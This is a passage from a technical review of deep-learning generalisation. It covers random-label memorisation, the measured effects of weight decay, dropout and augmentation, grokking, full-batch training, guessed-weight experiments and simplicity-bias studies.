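Zhang and colleagues gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a label drawn at random from the ten classes, then trained networks with the same settings as on the real labels. A network can get such labels right only by memorising each image. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network from Google, reached 100% training accuracy on the 50,000 images. A small AlexNet and two fully connected networks reached at least 99.3%. Accuracy on test images was about 10%, as expected from guessing. Training took only a few times longer than on real labels. The networks could even fit images of random noise, and began to do so sooner than with the randomly labelled photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images differ from one another more than photographs of the same kind of object do.

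The number of parameters made this possible. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs for n examples with d input values each. The construction projects the examples onto a line so that no two coincide, then gives each example a hidden unit that switches on just below its position. The first example activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on, so the output weights can be solved for one after another. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, and the small Inception has 1.65 million. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent will find such a solution, which is why the experiment was needed.

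The same test on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, used the full-sized Inception v3. Without countermeasures, the network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. It fitted 87.8% with weight decay, and 91.2% with both weight decay and dropout. Weight decay stopped the small AlexNet from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10, so countermeasures can block memorisation, but at their usual strengths they mostly didn't.

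*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this matters. If large networks generalised because training effectively confined them to a simple set of functions, the gap between training and test error would be small whatever the labels were. Random labels force the test error up to chance, so the training error would also be high, but it was close to zero.

The argument works against countermeasures that put a hard limit on capacity, but it is much weaker against a preference like Wilson's soft inductive bias. Such a preference can lead to a simple fit when the labels follow a pattern and to a complicated one when they don't, because then no simple function fits. A network's ability to memorise noise is therefore weak evidence of which function it will learn from real data.

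### Accuracy with and without countermeasures

Zhang and colleagues found the following test accuracies, in per cent, for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with its real labels. The augmentation was random cropping, and a dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Network | Parameters | Cropping and weight decay | Cropping only | Weight decay only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 89.05 | 89.31 | 86.03 | 85.75 |
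| Same, no batch normalisation | 1.65 million | – | – | 83.00 | 82.00 |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 81.22 | 79.66 | 77.36 | 76.07 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | – | – | 53.35 | 52.39 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | – | – | 50.39 | 50.51 |

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using averages over each batch. Its purpose is to make training easier, though it usually improves generalisation too.

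They tested dropout only on ImageNet, with Inception v3. The last column gives the highest test accuracy reached during training, which shows how much early stopping could have added.

| Augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Final test accuracy | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 92.18 | 77.84 | – |
| yes | no | no | 92.33 | 72.95 | – |
| no | no | yes | 90.60 | 67.18 | 72.57 |
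| no | no | no | 99.53 | 59.80 | 63.16 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded from these results and the random-label experiments that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error". The 2021 republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, keeps that sentence and adds a survey of later work, including double descent and the growing interest in regularisation by the training algorithm.

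Explicit countermeasures are clearly "not necessary" for doing better than guessing, but they matter to an engineer who wants few mistakes. A network that had only memorised its training images would score 0.1% on ImageNet, and Inception scored 59.8% with every explicit countermeasure off, so something else must produce most of that accuracy. Removing the countermeasures still raised the error on ImageNet from 22.2% to 40.2%, which is 81% more mistakes. The small Inception made 30% more mistakes on CIFAR-10.

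Zhang and colleagues also argued that changing the architecture brings larger gains than regularisation. The CIFAR-10 results support this, since the convolutional networks beat the fully connected ones by more than 20 points and no countermeasure added more than about four. The argument doesn't hold for the ImageNet results on top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the network's five highest-ranked labels. AlexNet scored 83.6% with countermeasures in 2012, while Inception v3 scored 93.9% with them and 80.4% without. The countermeasures therefore added 13.5 points and the newer design about 10, though AlexNet's score came from a competition rather than a matched experiment.

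The ImageNet results also show that one countermeasure can partly replace another. Augmentation alone recovered 13 of the 18 points lost. Weight decay with ideal early stopping reached 72.57%, almost the same as augmentation alone, although choosing the stopping point on the test images slightly inflates that figure. An experiment that removes one countermeasure and leaves the others in place will therefore usually underestimate what that countermeasure can do.

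What produces the remaining accuracy? Zhang and colleagues point to the training algorithm, using a linear model as an illustration. If X is the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and the weights w start at zero, every step of stochastic gradient descent adds a multiple of some training input to w. The final weights must then have the form w = Xᵀα. If they also fit the targets y exactly, then

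$$XX^{\top}\alpha = y$$

which has only one solution when no training input is a combination of the others. It is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, so the algorithm has chosen one fit out of infinitely many without any penalty. They solved a version of this equation for MNIST and got a test error of 1.2%, and adding an L2 penalty did not improve it. But the size of the weights was a poor guide to accuracy. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the length of the weight vector rose from about 220 to 390, while the test error halved.

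### Augmentation in place of weight decay and dropout

Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, argued that augmentation shouldn't count as explicit regularisation, because it doesn't limit what a network can learn. They trained three convolutional networks with and without weight decay and dropout, at three levels of augmentation, keeping all other settings from the original papers. The table gives test accuracies for two of the networks. All-CNN is fairly small (1.3 million parameters in the CIFAR version), and WRN is a wide residual network with 36.5 million. The augmentation here is light (mirroring and small shifts).

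| Network and data | No countermeasures | Decay and dropout | Augmentation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | 84.53 | 90.04 | 93.26 | 93.26 |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-100 | 57.99 | 66.50 | 69.26 | 70.85 |
| All-CNN, ImageNet | 56.53 | 58.09 | 63.79 | 63.35 |
| WRN, CIFAR-10 | 89.56 | 91.44 | 94.71 | 95.01 |
| WRN, CIFAR-100 | 68.16 | 71.67 | 77.08 | 77.58 |
| WRN, ImageNet | 61.29 | 54.67 | 69.80 | 68.84 |

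Augmentation did better than weight decay and dropout combined in every row. Adding them to augmentation changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +1.6 points. Hernández-García and König did not adjust the learning rate or any other setting to suit networks without weight decay, so those networks might have done slightly better with tuning.

The same study includes a case where the countermeasures mattered far more. All-CNN without batch normalisation scored 39.0% on CIFAR-100 with no countermeasures and 65.6% with all three. Adding batch normalisation alone raised the score from 39.0% to 58.0%. An ablation run only on a network with batch normalisation would therefore show the countermeasures adding 13 points, although they added 27 on the older design.

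Hernández-García and König also claimed that weight decay and dropout adapt badly when conditions change. With light augmentation, making All-CNN deeper raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy slightly without weight decay and dropout (93.26% to 93.46%), but lowered it from 93.26% to 85.04% with them. They tuned nothing for the new depth, so the result is a useful warning about copying settings from one network to another, but it isn't evidence against well-chosen weight decay. *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks* (2019) gives the same explanation, that weight decay and dropout need new settings for each architecture and amount of data.

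The paper's claim about small datasets is weaker. With half the data, networks that had weight decay and dropout but no augmentation kept 83% of their full-data accuracy on average, against 88% for networks with no countermeasures. But the networks with weight decay and dropout had higher full-data accuracy to begin with. In the CIFAR accuracies the paper lists, they were still ahead with half the data and with a tenth of it, and fell behind only with 500 training images. On a tenth of CIFAR-10, for example, WRN scored 70.7% with weight decay and dropout and 60.4% with no countermeasures.

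### Training recipes for larger image networks

Later studies of ImageNet recipes started from networks that already had some countermeasures and measured the gain from adding more. Additional augmentation sometimes helped very little. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) tested it on ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, trained on randomly cropped images. Adding colour distortion and blurring raised the network's best accuracy from 76.5% to 76.7%, but only with 500 epochs of training instead of 90. With 90 epochs, the extra augmentation lowered accuracy. A version four times as wide improved from 78.4% to 78.9% without needing longer training.

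Changing more of the training recipe had a larger effect. In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), changes to the training methods alone raised the accuracy of a 200-layer ResNet from 79.0% to 82.2%, about three-quarters of the total improvement in the study. The gain came from both longer training and regularisation, and their effects are hard to separate. Training for 350 epochs improved accuracy only with the extra regularisation; without it, the model overfitted and accuracy fell. Weight decay also had to be reduced as other countermeasures were added, which is another sign that the countermeasures overlap.

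Vision transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks, can lose more accuracy when a countermeasure is removed. In *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) removed stochastic depth, a relative of dropout that skips whole blocks of layers at random, from a transformer called ViT-B. With mixup still in use, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 81.6% to 77.0% while its training loss fell from 2.82 to 2.26, as one would expect from overfitting. Mixer-B, another large network without convolutions, lost two points. In much smaller networks, using stochastic depth at standard settings lowered accuracy.

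### Weight decay and dropout as aids to optimisation

A countermeasure can improve test accuracy without reducing overfitting if it helps the network fit the training data. D'Angelo and colleagues found good evidence of this for weight decay. They trained a language model with 124 million parameters for roughly one pass over the text. Even without weight decay, its loss was almost the same on training text and new text, so there was no overfitting to prevent. Weight decay still lowered the final loss.

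Their explanation is that weight decay changes the size of the training steps relative to the weights. In a simplified form of Adam, every weight moves by the same distance η in the direction that lowers the loss. If u is the weight vector divided by its length, so that it records only the vector's direction, one step gives

$$u_{t+1} \;\propto\; u_t - \frac{\eta}{(1-\eta\lambda)\,\lVert w_t\rVert}\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla L(w_t)\big)$$

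Since ηλ is tiny, the direction turns at a rate of about η/‖w‖. Weight decay keeps ‖w‖ small, so the direction turns faster, much as it would with a higher learning rate. To test this, D'Angelo and colleagues trained a model without weight decay and adjusted its learning rate throughout the run to match the η/‖w‖ of a run with decay. The two loss curves matched from start to finish. This is stronger evidence than a plain ablation, because the experiment removes weight decay and then restores its effect by adjusting the learning rate.

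The match held only in 32-bit arithmetic. Developers usually train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps 7 bits of each number's fraction instead of 23. The run without weight decay broke down partway in that format. In a separate test with longer sequences and a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without weight decay diverged, and adding weight decay prevented the divergence. An engineer may therefore need weight decay for numerical stability alone.

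Weight decay improves generalisation when networks see the same image data many times, but D'Angelo and colleagues attribute this to the noise it sustains during training. Their networks still reached zero training error with weight decay. They write in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but soften "never" to "seldom" in their conclusion. Even the softer claim covers a narrow range of experiments, and when text was repeated over many epochs, whether extra parameters helped depended on the strength of the weight decay.

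Liu, Xu and colleagues report that dropout can also help a network that is underfitting. A small vision transformer trained with dropout had smaller gradients than one trained without it, yet its weights moved further from their starting point because successive steps pointed in more similar directions. For about the first 1,000 steps, the gradient from each small batch was also closer to the gradient for the whole dataset than it was without dropout, but after that it was further away.

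They therefore used dropout only early in training and then switched it off. For the smallest transformer, ViT-T, this lowered the final training loss from 3.443 to 3.394 and raised accuracy from 73.9% to 74.3%, while dropout throughout training cut accuracy to 67.9%. As their explanation predicts, the gain disappeared with batches of 8,192 images, where the gradient is already close to that of the whole dataset. Early dropout had no effect on ViT-B, which is large enough to overfit. The gains were small, around half a point, but consistent across four kinds of network.

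Early dropout has not helped language models. When Liu, Bauer and Manning switched dropout off after 35% of single-epoch training, the models still did worse than those that never used it. In a sweep on the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less damage than 0.3. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32j*, a post on a personal blog, reports a similar result for a 163-million-parameter model trained on 3.26 billion tokens. Removing dropout lowered the test loss from 3.69 to 3.64, and cutting weight decay from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered it by almost as much. Each figure comes from one run, so the post is weak evidence on its own.

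Dropout rates in published models have also fallen. The original rate was 0.5, models such as BERT and GPT-2 used 0.1, and papers on more recent language models report none. If countermeasures made large networks generalise, the largest networks should need the most. The recent models instead train on so much text that little of it is repeated.

### Grokking

In the examples so far, removing a countermeasure reduced a network's accuracy, but in grokking it can eliminate that accuracy entirely. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small tables of arithmetic, such as addition modulo 31, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 31. The network is trained on some of the 961 possible pairs and has to work out the answers for the rest. In some cases a network memorised its training pairs but did no better than chance on the others until, after much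 more training, it reached perfect accuracy on those too. The smaller the training set, the longer this took.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed that grokking depends on the size of the weights. When they plotted loss against the length of the weight vector, the training loss was shaped like an L and the test loss like a U. Any sufficiently large weights fit the training data, but only weights of intermediate size predict well. A network that starts with large weights memorises quickly, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights until they reach the bottom of the U. By adjusting the size of the starting weights, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic.

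If weight decay alone acted on the weights, they would shrink in proportion to e^(−ηλt), so the delay should be proportional to 1/(ηλ). *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports results close to this. For a fully connected network with a learning rate η of 0.03, the average delay was 220,000 steps with a decay λ of 0.0001 and 25,333 steps with a decay of 0.001. These delays are 66% and 76% of 1/(ηλ), which is about 333,000 and 33,000 steps respectively. Increasing the decay further gave worse results.

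Networks trained without weight decay often fail to generalise, at least within the training times tested. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which used addition modulo 31, none of five networks trained with Adam and no weight decay generalised within 15,000 epochs, and their final test accuracy was zero. Every network with a nonzero decay of up to 0.003 generalised, but at 0.01 the networks could not fit even the training pairs. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports a less clear-cut result for a 12,000-parameter network learning addition modulo 10, where 20% of runs grokked without decay, 27% at a decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0.

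Some networks grok without weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes this for modular addition and subtraction with Adam. The weights grew throughout training, which contradicts the idea that they must shrink before grokking. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that delayed generalisation can happen without weight decay in a simplified model. In that model, regularisation can change the delay or prevent the network from reaching a given accuracy.

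*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings. A network that has memorised its data can keep lowering its training loss by scaling up its weights. In 32-bit arithmetic, when the score for the correct answer leads the others by more than about 17, the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1. The loss becomes zero and learning stalls before the network has found the rule. Weight decay prevents this by shrinking the weights. Removing the part of each gradient that only scales up the weights also leads to generalisation, without the usual delay. On this account, weight decay is the most reliable way to produce grokking, but other methods can also work if they keep the network learning.

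Arithmetic tables are an extreme case because they contain no noise, an exact rule covers every entry, and memorising some entries does not help a network predict the others. Memorisation helps more with photographs, since a new picture of a cat resembles many of the old ones. A countermeasure can therefore make the difference between failure and perfect accuracy on a table but have much less effect on ImageNet.

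### Which explanatory claim survives

The evidence contradicts the strong form of the explanatory claim, that large networks generalise because countermeasures stop them from memorising. Inception could memorise random labels despite its countermeasures, and it still classified most new photographs correctly without them. The single-epoch language models generalise without dropout, and weight decay helps them mostly for reasons unrelated to overfitting.

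The experiments support a weaker claim, that countermeasures explain part of the accuracy of many large networks. How much they explain depends on what else is helping the network generalise. They added about three percentage points for the small Inception on CIFAR-10, 18 for Inception on ImageNet, and 27 for All-CNN on CIFAR-100 without batch normalisation. Some networks learning modular addition generalised only with weight decay. Because the effect varies so much, an ablation on one network is a poor basis for predicting the result on another.

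With the countermeasures switched off, the networks still had architectures designed for their data and, as in the size sweeps, learned from small random batches. These experiments therefore can't separate the effects of the architecture, the noise from those batches and gradient descent itself on the accuracy that remained.

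## Experiments that replace the training algorithm

Countermeasures explain only part of the accuracy of most image classifiers, so implicit regularisation by the training algorithm may explain some of the rest. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes this as a common belief among researchers.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) could help large networks generalise because it follows the gradient from small random starting weights, because its small batches add noise, or both. Alternatively, the architecture could be responsible. If most weight settings that fit the training data also predict well on new data, almost any method of finding one will work. Researchers have tested these possibilities by removing first the noise and then the gradient from training.

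### Training on the whole dataset at once

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using the gradient over all 50,000 images at every step. The network did badly at first, and they changed the training procedure in stages until the network performed as well as one trained with SGD.

| Training method | Passes through the data | Updates | Accuracy on held-out images (%) |
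|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42 |
| Longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| Gradient penalty added, learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.54 |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68 |

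SGD makes 390 updates in each pass through the data, while full-batch training makes one. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, which keeps training stable where the loss is steep. Longer training and clipping together closed 18.4 of the 20.3 points between the two methods, and by then the full-batch training loss was close to SGD's. Most of the original gap therefore arose because full-batch training had not reduced the training loss as far as SGD had.

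The gradient penalty closed the rest of the gap, and it comes from an analysis of gradient descent itself. If the steps were infinitely small, the weights would follow a smooth path down the loss. Real steps of size η leave that path, and to a good approximation they follow the smooth path of a different loss:

$$L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\lVert \nabla L(w)\rVert^2$$

To check this in one dimension, take L = w²/2 and η = 0.1. One step of gradient descent multiplies w by 0.9. The smooth path on L over the same time multiplies it by e^(−0.1), or 0.9048, and the smooth path on the modified loss by e^(−0.105), or 0.9003. When SGD cycles through k batches with losses L₁ to L_k, the penalty becomes an average over the batches:

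$$L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4k}\sum_{b=1}^{k}\lVert \nabla L_b(w)\rVert^2$$

Suppose two batches have gradients of +1 and −1 for some weight. The full gradient is zero, so full-batch training does not change the weight, but the penalty is still positive. The penalty therefore favours solutions where each batch is near its own minimum over solutions where the batch gradients cancel out. Geiping and colleagues computed the penalty on fixed blocks of images, so it added no randomness. Adding it to ordinary SGD changed the accuracy very little, to 95.81%, as one would expect if SGD already has the same effect implicitly.

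Random cropping and mirroring still added noise, so Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of each image in advance and trained only on those. The full-batch network scored 95.11% and SGD 95.20%. With no augmentation, the full-batch network scored 89.17% and SGD, after retuning, 90.07%. Three other architectures scored slightly higher with the full-batch method than with SGD, and a fourth, VGG-16, scored half a percentage point lower.

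These results show that an image classifier can generalise well without noise from small batches. They don't show that it can do so without regularisation, because the full-batch networks used weight decay throughout and needed an explicit penalty to match SGD. Without the penalty, the network got 6.2% of the images wrong, compared with 4.3% with it. The noise or its substitute therefore removed about 30% of the remaining errors, a useful gain but a small part of the network's total accuracy. (Small batches also helped Min's language models on repeated text, where no one in these studies tried to replace them with a penalty.)

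### Guessing the weights

All of these networks were still trained by following a gradient. An earlier study, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, had trained one image network with 11 gradient methods and two that don't use gradients, and with all 13 methods it generalised far better than a linear model. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tried a method with no search direction. Their "guess and check" procedure draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, keeps the network if it classifies every training image correctly, and otherwise starts again.

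This is feasible only for tiny datasets. A procedure that labelled n images by tossing a coin would need 2ⁿ attempts on average to get them all right, which is 65,536 for 16 images and about 4.3 billion for 32. Chiang and colleagues therefore used 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Their network was LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters. It can fit the training images and still misclassify every test image.

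The guessed networks still did much better than linear models, and about as well as networks trained with SGD to a similar loss. Chiang and colleagues explained this with the volume hypothesis, under which weight settings that generalise well fill far more of the space of possible weights than those that fit the training data but generalise badly. They also reported that wider guessed networks did better.

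The result depends heavily on comparing networks with similar losses. A network that already fits its data can lower its loss just by scaling up its weights, so Chiang and colleagues rescaled each layer's weights to a standard length, sorted the networks by the resulting loss, and compared guessed and trained networks within each narrow range of loss. They acknowledged that without this sorting, SGD would do much better than guessing, because most guessed networks have higher losses.

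### Width, depth and the starting weights

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison and traced much of the similarity to the starting weights. They produced 2,000 LeNets with each method, all of which correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, the trained networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and the guessed networks averaged 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, SGD reached 96.3%.

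With large starting weights, the scores are so extreme that the gradient almost vanishes once every training image is classified correctly. SGD then nearly stops, even if the boundary between the classes passes very close to some of the images. With smaller starting weights, SGD keeps moving the boundary away from them. The guessed networks' predictions don't depend on the scale of the weights, because in these networks multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same positive number doesn't change which label scores highest.

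Peleg and Hein also started SGD from 500 guessed networks that already fitted the training images perfectly. This further training raised the networks' average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. This is strong evidence that SGD selects better solutions among those that fit, at least for this task.

Peleg and Hein then varied the width of LeNet, from 269 to 43,746 parameters for MNIST, without weight decay or augmentation. Networks trained with SGD improved as they widened. The guessed networks stayed at about the same accuracy, apart from a slight early improvement on CIFAR-10, and the probability that random weights fit the training data also barely changed. The same pattern appeared in a fully connected network and a small ResNet. They concluded that the benefit of width comes from SGD and not from the architecture.

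This contradicts Chiang and colleagues' report that wider guessed networks do better, because the two studies measured loss differently. Peleg and Hein rescaled the loss using an estimate of how fast the correct label's lead can change as the image changes. If the label leads by 6 and the lead can change by at most 2 per unit of change in the image, the image must change by at least 3 units before the label flips. Chiang and colleagues used the sizes of the weights, which overestimate this maximum rate, and can do so by more in wide networks. Within a narrow range of loss, guessed networks improve with width on Chiang's scale and get worse on Peleg and Hein's. Peleg and Hein rely mainly on average test accuracy instead, which needs no such scale.

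Depth had a different effect. With more layers, guessed networks predicted worse and were harder to find, while networks trained with SGD did about the same or worse, depending on the task. Because the results for both methods changed in broadly the same direction, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, because deeper networks often do better with enough data. The pattern can also reverse in simpler models. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that in matrix factorisation, where the model is a product of matrices, guessing gets worse with width and better with depth.

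The two groups disagree partly because they emphasise different parts of the same result. On the task with digits 0 and 7, where chance accuracy is 50%, guessed networks scored about 33 points above chance, compared with 46 for normally trained networks. That supports the idea that the architecture accounts for much of the generalisation. But the guessed networks made more than four times as many mistakes, which matters more to anyone who wants accurate predictions.

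Peleg and Hein used batches of only two images, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of following the gradient from the effect of noise. It also raises a doubt about the practical claim, because the advantage of a large network may depend partly on the algorithm. When they trained their narrowest network on 400 images, it still fitted all of them and predicted well, so good weights existed even at that size, but SGD did not find them when it had few images. A better algorithm might make a small network predict better.

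### A built-in preference for simple functions

If random weights that fit the data tend to predict well, the next question is which functions random networks compute. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs can be combined in 2⁷ = 128 ways, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ such lists, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If every function were equally likely, ten billion randomly sampled networks would almost certainly all compute different functions.

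Instead, some functions turned up again and again. The frequencies fitted a formula under which the most common function appears about once in 89 draws, and the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were all simple, in the sense that a compression algorithm could describe their lists of answers briefly. If K(f) is this measure of complexity for a function f, the probability of drawing f obeyed an approximate upper limit

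$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where a and b are constants that don't depend on f. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar correlation between probability and simplicity when a four-layer convolutional network with random weights labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

The bias of randomly sampled networks towards certain functions explains generalisation only if training picks functions roughly as random sampling would. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) tested this by estimating, for functions that fit the training data perfectly, how often SGD and random sampling each arrive at them. The two correlated closely, and the paper concludes that SGD is not the main source of the bias. Peleg and Hein object that the estimates for random sampling rely on an approximation that holds only for infinitely wide networks.

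A correlation also can't show that the preference for simplicity causes the good predictions, so Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, deliberately weakened that preference. They used tanh units, for which a wider spread of random weights makes complicated functions more likely. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. When the true function was simple, networks with a weaker preference for simplicity made many more errors than those with a stronger one. When the function was very complicated, both kinds of network did badly.

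The preference has to be strong because complicated functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the total probability at that level of complexity is proportional to

$$2^{K} \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

With α = 1, the two effects cancel, and a random network is equally likely to be simple or complicated. With α = 0.8, a level of complexity 100 units higher is about a million times as likely. In the ordinary networks, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity. In the weakened networks, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complicated functions together had most of the total probability.

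In a related test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every trained network whose function was more complicated than a set limit. As they raised the limit above the complexity of the true function, errors rose steadily for a learner with no preference among functions that fit the training data, but hardly changed for the ordinary network. This fits Wilson's account of soft inductive bias, because a strong enough preference for simple functions makes a limit on capacity unnecessary.

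They also predicted, without training any networks, which functions SGD would find. They multiplied the probability that a random network has complexity K by the chance that the best functions of that complexity fit m training examples. For instance, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples with probability 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. The predictions were close to the results of 1,000 SGD runs for both the ordinary and the weakened networks. This is good evidence that the architecture and the spread of its weights explain most of the behaviour in this small system.

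The evidence from images is weaker. Fully connected networks trained on 1,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also predicted worse when the starting weights had a wider spread. But that change affects SGD as well as the preference for simple functions, and Peleg and Hein had shown that large starting weights can badly affect SGD. Mingard and colleagues could not separate the two effects because they could not calculate the same prediction for images. They also stopped training as soon as a network fitted every example, so their results leave out any improvement from continuing past that point, such as the gain from 82.5% to 95% in the guessed networks.

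Mingard and colleagues try to explain why large networks generalise at all, and treat further improvements in accuracy as a separate question, which makes the results easier to reconcile. They accept that SGD can add useful biases, especially when networks learn new features from large datasets, and think that much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from such effects.

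### Measuring implicit regularisation as a penalty

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, published a more direct approach in May 2026. They ask which explicit penalty would have led to the weights that training actually produced. If the final weights w minimise the loss plus some penalty R, the two gradients must cancel:

$$\nabla R(w) = -\nabla L(w)$$

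The researcher can compute the right-hand side, choose a family of penalties, and find the member that matches best. For example, the L2 penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² has gradient λw. If the final weights are (2, 1) and the loss gradient is (−0.2, −0.1), then λ = 0.1 gives an exact match. If the loss gradient is (−0.2, 0.1), the best λ is 0.06, but the penalty then accounts for only 36% of the squared length of the loss gradient, so some other penalty or process must be involved. A second version of the method compares individual training steps with the path that the loss alone would produce.

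Rudoler and colleagues first tried cases with known answers. They trained networks with L1 and L2 penalties of various strengths and recovered both strengths accurately when the penalties were moderate. Very weak penalties affected the weights too little to be recovered accurately, and strong ones pushed so many weights close to zero that the two types became hard to tell apart. In another test, they recovered the gradient penalty that theory predicts for a given step size.

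Early stopping in linear regression is also exactly equivalent to a penalty whose strength differs by direction. In the earlier example with a learning rate of 0.01, stopping after 100 steps is equivalent to an L2 penalty of 0.995 in the shallowest direction, 0.58 in the middle one and almost zero in the steepest. Rudoler and colleagues recovered this pattern for a model with ten weights by combining runs on ten datasets. From a single run, they fitted a simpler penalty that differed from the true one but reproduced the final weights. Finding a penalty that reproduces a trained model therefore doesn't establish what regularised it.

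The next experiment applied the method to dropout in MNIST classifiers, since theory gives no exact answer for deep networks. The best single L2 penalty explained only a small part of the loss gradient, and networks retrained with that penalty instead of dropout did not match the original test performance. Dropout in deep networks therefore has effects that a uniform L2 penalty doesn't capture, although the two are equivalent in simple linear models.

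The method can miss gradient descent's basic tendency to select some perfect fits over others, which matters for explaining generalisation. In the linear example from Zhang and colleagues, gradient descent selects the exact fit with the smallest weights, but the loss gradient is zero there, so the method would estimate a penalty of zero from the final weights. It is better suited to studying techniques that a researcher can remove, such as dropout or early stopping.

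### From a few images to large networks

Geiping and colleagues used full-sized networks and a standard dataset, so their result is the easiest to apply to other image classifiers. The guessing experiments are much harder to extend, because the number of guesses grows exponentially with the number of images. Chiang and colleagues tried somewhat larger datasets with methods that change the weights at random and keep the improvements, and again found accuracy similar to SGD's. They acknowledged that this doesn't test the volume hypothesis directly, since a step-by-step search may itself favour some solutions over others. Madhow and Wang (2026) provide some theoretical support at larger sizes, proving in *Deep lifts* that randomly drawn networks that fit the data can generalise when a much smaller network explains the data.

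The size of each effect will probably change with more training data. Sixteen images leave many possible boundaries between two digits, so the choice among them matters a lot, and the network has little data from which to learn new features. With millions of images, the data rule out more of the bad solutions, but SGD can do more to shape what the network learns. The finding that guessed networks achieve about 70% of the gain over chance therefore can't be used as an estimate for a modern image classifier or language model.

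## Tests with small tables, noisy labels and adversarial inputs

Most of the experiments so far used photographs or text with mostly correct labels, where large networks do well. The practical claim is harder to defend when the data are a small table, when many labels are wrong, or when someone alters the inputs to cause mistakes. The claim is also easy to test unfairly.

*Datasetv4 Scaling Laws* (2026), an automated experiment on the board game Go, trained four networks with 8 million to 964 million parameters on 6.6 million positions. All four reached nearly the same lowest validation loss, about 2.46, then overfitted. By the fourth epoch the loss was 2.70 for the smallest network and 3.11 for one with 472 million parameters. The report concludes that larger models bring no benefit on this dataset. But every network used a weight decay of 0.01, and Kim and colleagues got similarly discouraging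 results with language models until they tuned the decay for each size. Even without that tuning, the larger Go networks were better at predicting the winner (60% to 64% accuracy at their lowest loss, against 54% for the smallest).

### Plain networks on tables

A table has one row per case and one column per feature, such as a customer's age or monthly bill. Its columns have no natural order, so a network can't use the built-in assumptions that help with images, and tables have no obvious equivalent of mirroring a photograph. For many years the usual choice for such data was gradient-boosted trees, a form of the boosting that Curth and colleagues studied.

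Kadra, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets*, suspected that networks lagged behind boosted trees because nobody had regularised them well enough. They fixed the network at nine layers of 512 units, with about two million weights. For each of 40 classification datasets, they searched for the best combination of 13 techniques, including weight decay, dropout, mixup, batch normalisation and averaging several saved copies of the network. Some techniques had an adjustable strength as well as an on-off switch, so there were 19 settings in total. The search ran for up to four days on 20 processor cores per dataset, and the boosted trees had the same limit.

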